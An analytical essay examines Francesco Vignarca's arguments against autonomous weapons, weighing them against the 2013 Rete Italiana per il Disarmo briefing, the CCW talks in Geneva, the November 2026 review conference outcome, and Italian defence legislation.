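Vignarca made his fullest case against autonomous weapons in the Sapienza speech that IRIAD Review printed. Speaking to physics and sociology students, he drew on films and football as well as law. He argued that weapons that work at a distance make attacks politically easier, and that autonomy would make them easier still. He also argued that war upsets the assumptions on which technical systems depend, and that when a machine picks the target, nobody is clearly responsible for the result. Finally, he said it is easier to ban a weapon before armies have used it than afterwards.

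### Cheaper wars

He began by arguing that the main effects of a new weapon are political. He said the American nuclear bombs now in Italy differ technically from the ones that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that the way governments deal with one another has changed more since 1945. He thinks artificial intelligence could matter as much. He also gave the older example of gunpowder, which he said changed how people thought about war and made wars easier to start.

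Vignarca argued that drones, too, had made it easier to resort to force. He said most observers agreed, although people with links to the military had recently begun to deny that drones changed anything. As evidence, he pointed to the dozens of drone raids that no longer made the news and to his example of the operator in Las Vegas.

A stronger objection is that autonomous weapons could save lives. In its 2013 briefing, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo set out supporters' claims that armies would need fewer soldiers on the battlefield, that attacks would be faster and more precise, and that machines do not get tired, frightened or angry. The network accepted that saving soldiers' lives is a sensible aim but feared that the danger would shift to civilians. It added that machines also lack compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians even when their commanders order it. It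 suggested that semi-autonomous weapons, with a person deciding whether to kill, could provide many of the same benefits.

That last reply fits badly with Vignarca's point about war becoming easier to wage. The man in Las Vegas has full control of his drone, and the strike is easy to order because no soldiers are at risk. A treaty that required a person to approve every attack would not change that. His point is therefore an argument against remote weapons in general. It applies to autonomy in particular only if removing the operator makes attacks even easier to order, which is plausible, since a government could then launch far more drones than it has people to fly them.

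### The spherical hen

Vignarca next drew on his physics background, telling the old joke about the physicist who can calculate how many eggs a hen will lay, provided the hen is spherical. Such models work only when somebody has fixed the assumptions, and in war those assumptions no longer hold. He noted that machines already engage targets in the strip between North and South Korea. These worry him too, but much less than the same machines would in a war, because nobody is supposed to be in the strip.

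An enemy will also try to fool the system. Vignarca illustrated this with the *Ocean's Eleven* films, in which thieves get past supposedly perfect security. But those thieves fool people as well as machines, so the example doesn't show that a human soldier would be harder to fool.

Tamburrini, who spoke before him, gave a more useful example. The Israeli Harpy circles for hours searching for a radar signal and then dives onto the source. Civilians may walk past a mobile radar after the launch, and a weapon built to detect radar will not detect them, though a person watching the scene might.

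Newer tests also support Vignarca's doubts about the technology. Cavalli (2026), in *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia*, described tests that Vals, a San Francisco company, published on 17 November. Vals showed drone images to 14 AI models, which repeatedly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. The tests used no real weapons, and Cavalli gives no error rate for human soldiers looking at the same images, so it remains unclear whether people would make fewer mistakes.

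Even more accurate technology would not fully satisfy him, because he wants someone behind the weapon who can reason and feel empathy.

### Who answers for the strike

When Vignarca spoke, the Israeli army was using artificial intelligence to choose targets in Gaza. He said these systems were not yet autonomous weapons, since people still ordered and carried out the bombing. But he asked whether the fault would lie with the pilot, the colonel who sent him, or the data the software had analysed if a bomb hit a school or a hospital. He was also troubled by the idea of choosing a target because a program predicts less harm there, which he saw as a technical form of dehumanisation.

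Although a commander is responsible in principle for the attacks he orders, whatever advice he takes, one who trusted a program in good faith is hard to punish, and the people who wrote the program never gave an order. The network had warned of this in 2013, adding that some officers might prefer autonomous weapons because it would be harder to hold anyone to account.

The Gaza example is also a problem for the network. In 2013 it offered semi-autonomous weapons as the acceptable alternative. In Gaza, people took part at every stage, yet Vignarca still thought responsibility was being lost. By his own reasoning, having a person approve the strike cannot be enough.

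### Meaningful human control

Governments had spent years disagreeing about what an autonomous weapon is. Vignarca instead proposed defining what the law should permit. He said that whatever anyone invents must remain under meaningful human control, and that the technical details did not interest him. He connected this with the Martens Clause, which dates from the late nineteenth century and holds that the principles of humanity protect people even where no treaty covers the case.

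A rule that defines the permitted weapon has the advantage of not going out of date when the technology changes. But much of the difficulty then lies in deciding what control is "meaningful". Somebody chose where to launch the Harpy, for example, and its makers could call that control.

Tamburrini described a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that gives the word more content. It would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour is hard to predict, and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. It would limit where, when and in what circumstances armies could use other autonomous weapons, and require meaningful human control over them. A court could apply such rules. A Harpy hunting a radar station briefly over open sea might be lawful, while one circling a town for hours would probably not be. Vignarca's shorter version leaves these limits out, although he said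 that a law has to be applicable as well as right in principle.

The dispute has since shifted to when humans must exercise control. In September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a broad description of autonomous weapons and on the importance of human control and judgement. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, they also agreed that control may be direct or indirect and may include measures taken before a weapon is used, while it is in use, or both. A government could argue from this that careful programming and testing provide enough control. Campaigners who want a person to supervise the attack itself will have to win that argument in the next round of talks.

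Human supervision can also fail if the supervisor defers to the machine. Tamburrini illustrated this risk with the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who saw a computer warning of five American missiles and correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Tamburrini doubted that an officer today would contradict a machine that had analysed far more data than he could. For human control to be meaningful, the person needs enough time and information to disagree with the machine, and superiors who will tolerate disagreement.

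### From a ban to a mixture of rules

In 2013 the network argued for a complete ban rather than regulation. It said a ban would be clearer and easier to enforce, while regulation would let the weapons exist, spread and reach repressive governments. It pointed out that even loyal troops may refuse to fire on their own people, and that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not have that worry.

Ten years later Vignarca still spoke of a treaty to ban these weapons, but his test for whether a weapon was lawful was meaningful human control. By the Senate meeting of January 2026 he was calling for norms that guarantee such control, and his statement published by Archivio Disarmo does not mention a ban. His wording has changed along with that of the international coalition, Stop Killer Robots, which now supports a "two-tier approach" that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

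The change is smaller than it sounds, because a rule requiring human control of every weapon forbids any weapon that humans cannot control. The rule also gives governments with automated air defences a reason to join. But some weapons that choose their own targets would become lawful, and the network's warning about dictators applies to them too. The network does not seem to have explained why that warning matters less now.

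His argument for acting early has dated faster. Vignarca recalled that armies once advertised the landmine as the perfect soldier, one that never eats, drinks or sleeps, and that governments banned it only after decades of use. With nuclear weapons, he said, campaigners are still trying to put everything back into Pandora's box. But blinding lasers, his precedent for acting in advance, were an easier case because they are one kind of device with one obvious effect, whereas autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to many weapons, sometimes by changing the software.

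It may also be too late to call the campaign preventive. In 2023 Vignarca acknowledged that autonomous or semi-autonomous systems partly existed but said they did not yet meet the definition. In January 2026 he said the world was getting ever closer to total autonomy. By August, Stop Killer Robots was telling governments in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* also calls them a reality. If they are right, the campaign now looks more like the one against landmines, which succeeded, though Vignarca himself says that approach is harder than prevention.

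### Murder and the penal code

Vignarca said he gets rather angry when people answer every appeal to humanitarian law by pointing out that armies break it anyway. He argued that nobody would take murder out of the penal code just because murders still happen. Rules set out what people should do and make it possible to punish those who don't. They also change behaviour over time, he said, and people in 2023 behaved differently from people in 1823 partly because of the laws passed in between.

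This is a good answer to the claim that a rule is worthless once somebody breaks it, but the comparison is weaker on enforcement. Police and courts enforce murder laws against everyone in the country, while a treaty binds only the states that join, and those most interested in autonomous weapons are the most likely to stay out. Cheating would also be hard to detect. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a person's approval.

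Treaties have some force even without an international police. Governments write them into national law, which companies and banks have to follow. In 2021, Italy passed a law against financing the makers of landmines and cluster munitions. But a ban does little to restrain countries that haven't joined it. Haski (2026) pointed out in *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l'umanità* that cluster munitions have come back into use in Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the treaty against them. Vignarca would probably accept much of this. In his Wilson Center interview, he said that campaigners who stop once the law is on paper have not finished the job.

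The United States and Russia object instead that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Fabrizio Battistelli of Archivio Disarmo replied at the Senate meeting that its principles are necessary but too general. Either side can invoke the Martens Clause, since a government may argue that a principle covering every future weapon makes a new treaty unnecessary. The network replied in 2013 that governments had already added specific treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions.

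### A majority in New York, consensus in Geneva

The talks take place under the CCW, a 1980 framework treaty with 128 member states and five protocols, each on a type of weapon or on the explosives that wars leave behind. Members choose which protocols to join. They decide what the expert group will work on, and can tell it to negotiate a new protocol, at a review conference every five years and a smaller meeting in the years between. These decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them.

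Vignarca called the CCW a swamp and a "Vietnam". He accused the great powers of playing for time and packing the defence, which he said is what a football team does when it is losing. Teams usually do that to protect a lead, which suits his argument better, because a government that wants no treaty gets what it wants for as long as the talks continue. His description leaves out the CCW's protocol banning blinding lasers, which shows that the forum can act early when the major powers are willing. When they were not willing to ban landmines, dissatisfied governments agreed the Ottawa Convention of 1997 outside the CCW.

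He expected a vote at the United Nations to break the deadlock. On 1 November 2023 the First Committee of the General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views, and the full Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 78/241. In the printed speech, however, Vignarca says the committee had voted to create an advisory body on artificial intelligence, and a footnote describes the AI Advisory Body that the Secretary-General announced on 26 October. No vote created that body. The rest of his account fits the resolution, including Italy's vote in favour, so either he or whoever transcribed the speech mixed up two events a few days apart.

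He predicted that the countries holding up regulation would no longer be able to do so. The Assembly decides by majority, and if the talks in Geneva produced nothing, other countries could negotiate outside the CCW, as they had over landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Campaigners had voiced a similar hope when the previous review conference failed in 2021. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of using consensus to hold the majority hostage and saw new hope for treaty negotiations in 2022, but the negotiations did not begin.

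Resolutions have continued to win large majorities in New York, where 163 countries voted for another on 29 October 2026, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But a vote for a report or more discussion commits a government to very little, and even the United States voted for the 2023 resolution. Vignarca was right that a majority can open another route, but wrong to think that having this route would stop a few states from blocking the first one, as the next conference showed.

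### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday the 21st. Seven countries that supported a treaty had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in both 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

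The conference kept the two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol. By Cavalli's account, the expert group must "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". The group's 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, with the same proviso. The experts have therefore moved from preparing elements to preparing the instrument itself, though it could still be a non-binding declaration.

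About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, had already described similar tactics, with states stalling CCW meetings by refusing to confirm the rules or by keeping observers out.

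Haski wrote that three countries had prevented a ban, and suggested that China shared their reluctance but could leave the veto to Moscow and Washington. The majority was asking for a binding instrument that could combine prohibitions with regulations, so "ban" is too strong a word.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. Vignarca's network called the mandate "watered down". Vignarca himself does not seem to have published a reaction, but in his 2023 speech he said that governments could negotiate elsewhere if the Geneva talks produced no result. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials now want governments to be ready to do so.

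### Italy in Geneva and in Rome

Italy agrees with much of what the network wants, but leaving the CCW would be awkward for it. In October 2025 Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2025) called the expert group's work a good basis for negotiations and asked for clear prohibitions and regulations in a CCW protocol. In September 2026 it again described the CCW as the appropriate forum, in a statement to the *Preparatory Committee of the Seventh Review Conference* (2026). In a provisional count, Stop Killer Robots placed Italy among the countries at the November conference that sought binding negotiations within a year, though Italy was open to a mixed instrument. The network passed on this count and Cavalli reported it, so it is weaker evidence than an official statement.

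Italy's record is not a firm guide to what it would do if other countries negotiated outside the CCW. It joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, both negotiated outside the CCW, but not the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Vignarca's network would have to persuade the government to negotiate in another forum, which may be easier than persuading it to change its policy on autonomous weapons.

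Italian law is less strict than the position Italy takes in Geneva. The 2025 law on artificial intelligence exempts the armed forces' national defence work, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems for exclusively military use. A government defence bill now before the Senate covers crewless ships and aircraft under "remote or autonomous" control. Cavalli sees the bill as contradicting Italy's diplomacy. This slightly overstates the conflict, because a drone that flies itself does not necessarily choose whom to attack, but the bill does not rule out drones that do.

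Three senators from the left-wing Alleanza Verdi e Sinistra, including Tino Magni, who hosted the network's meeting in January, have proposed amendments to change this. The amendments would exclude weapons that can select and hit targets without meaningful human control, and would give parliamentary committees a binding say, by a two-thirds majority, on each new purchasing programme. The government had not accepted them at the beginning of December. If it did, Italy would adopt the network's standard without waiting for Geneva. The 2013 briefing had proposed something similar, asking for national moratoria as a first step.
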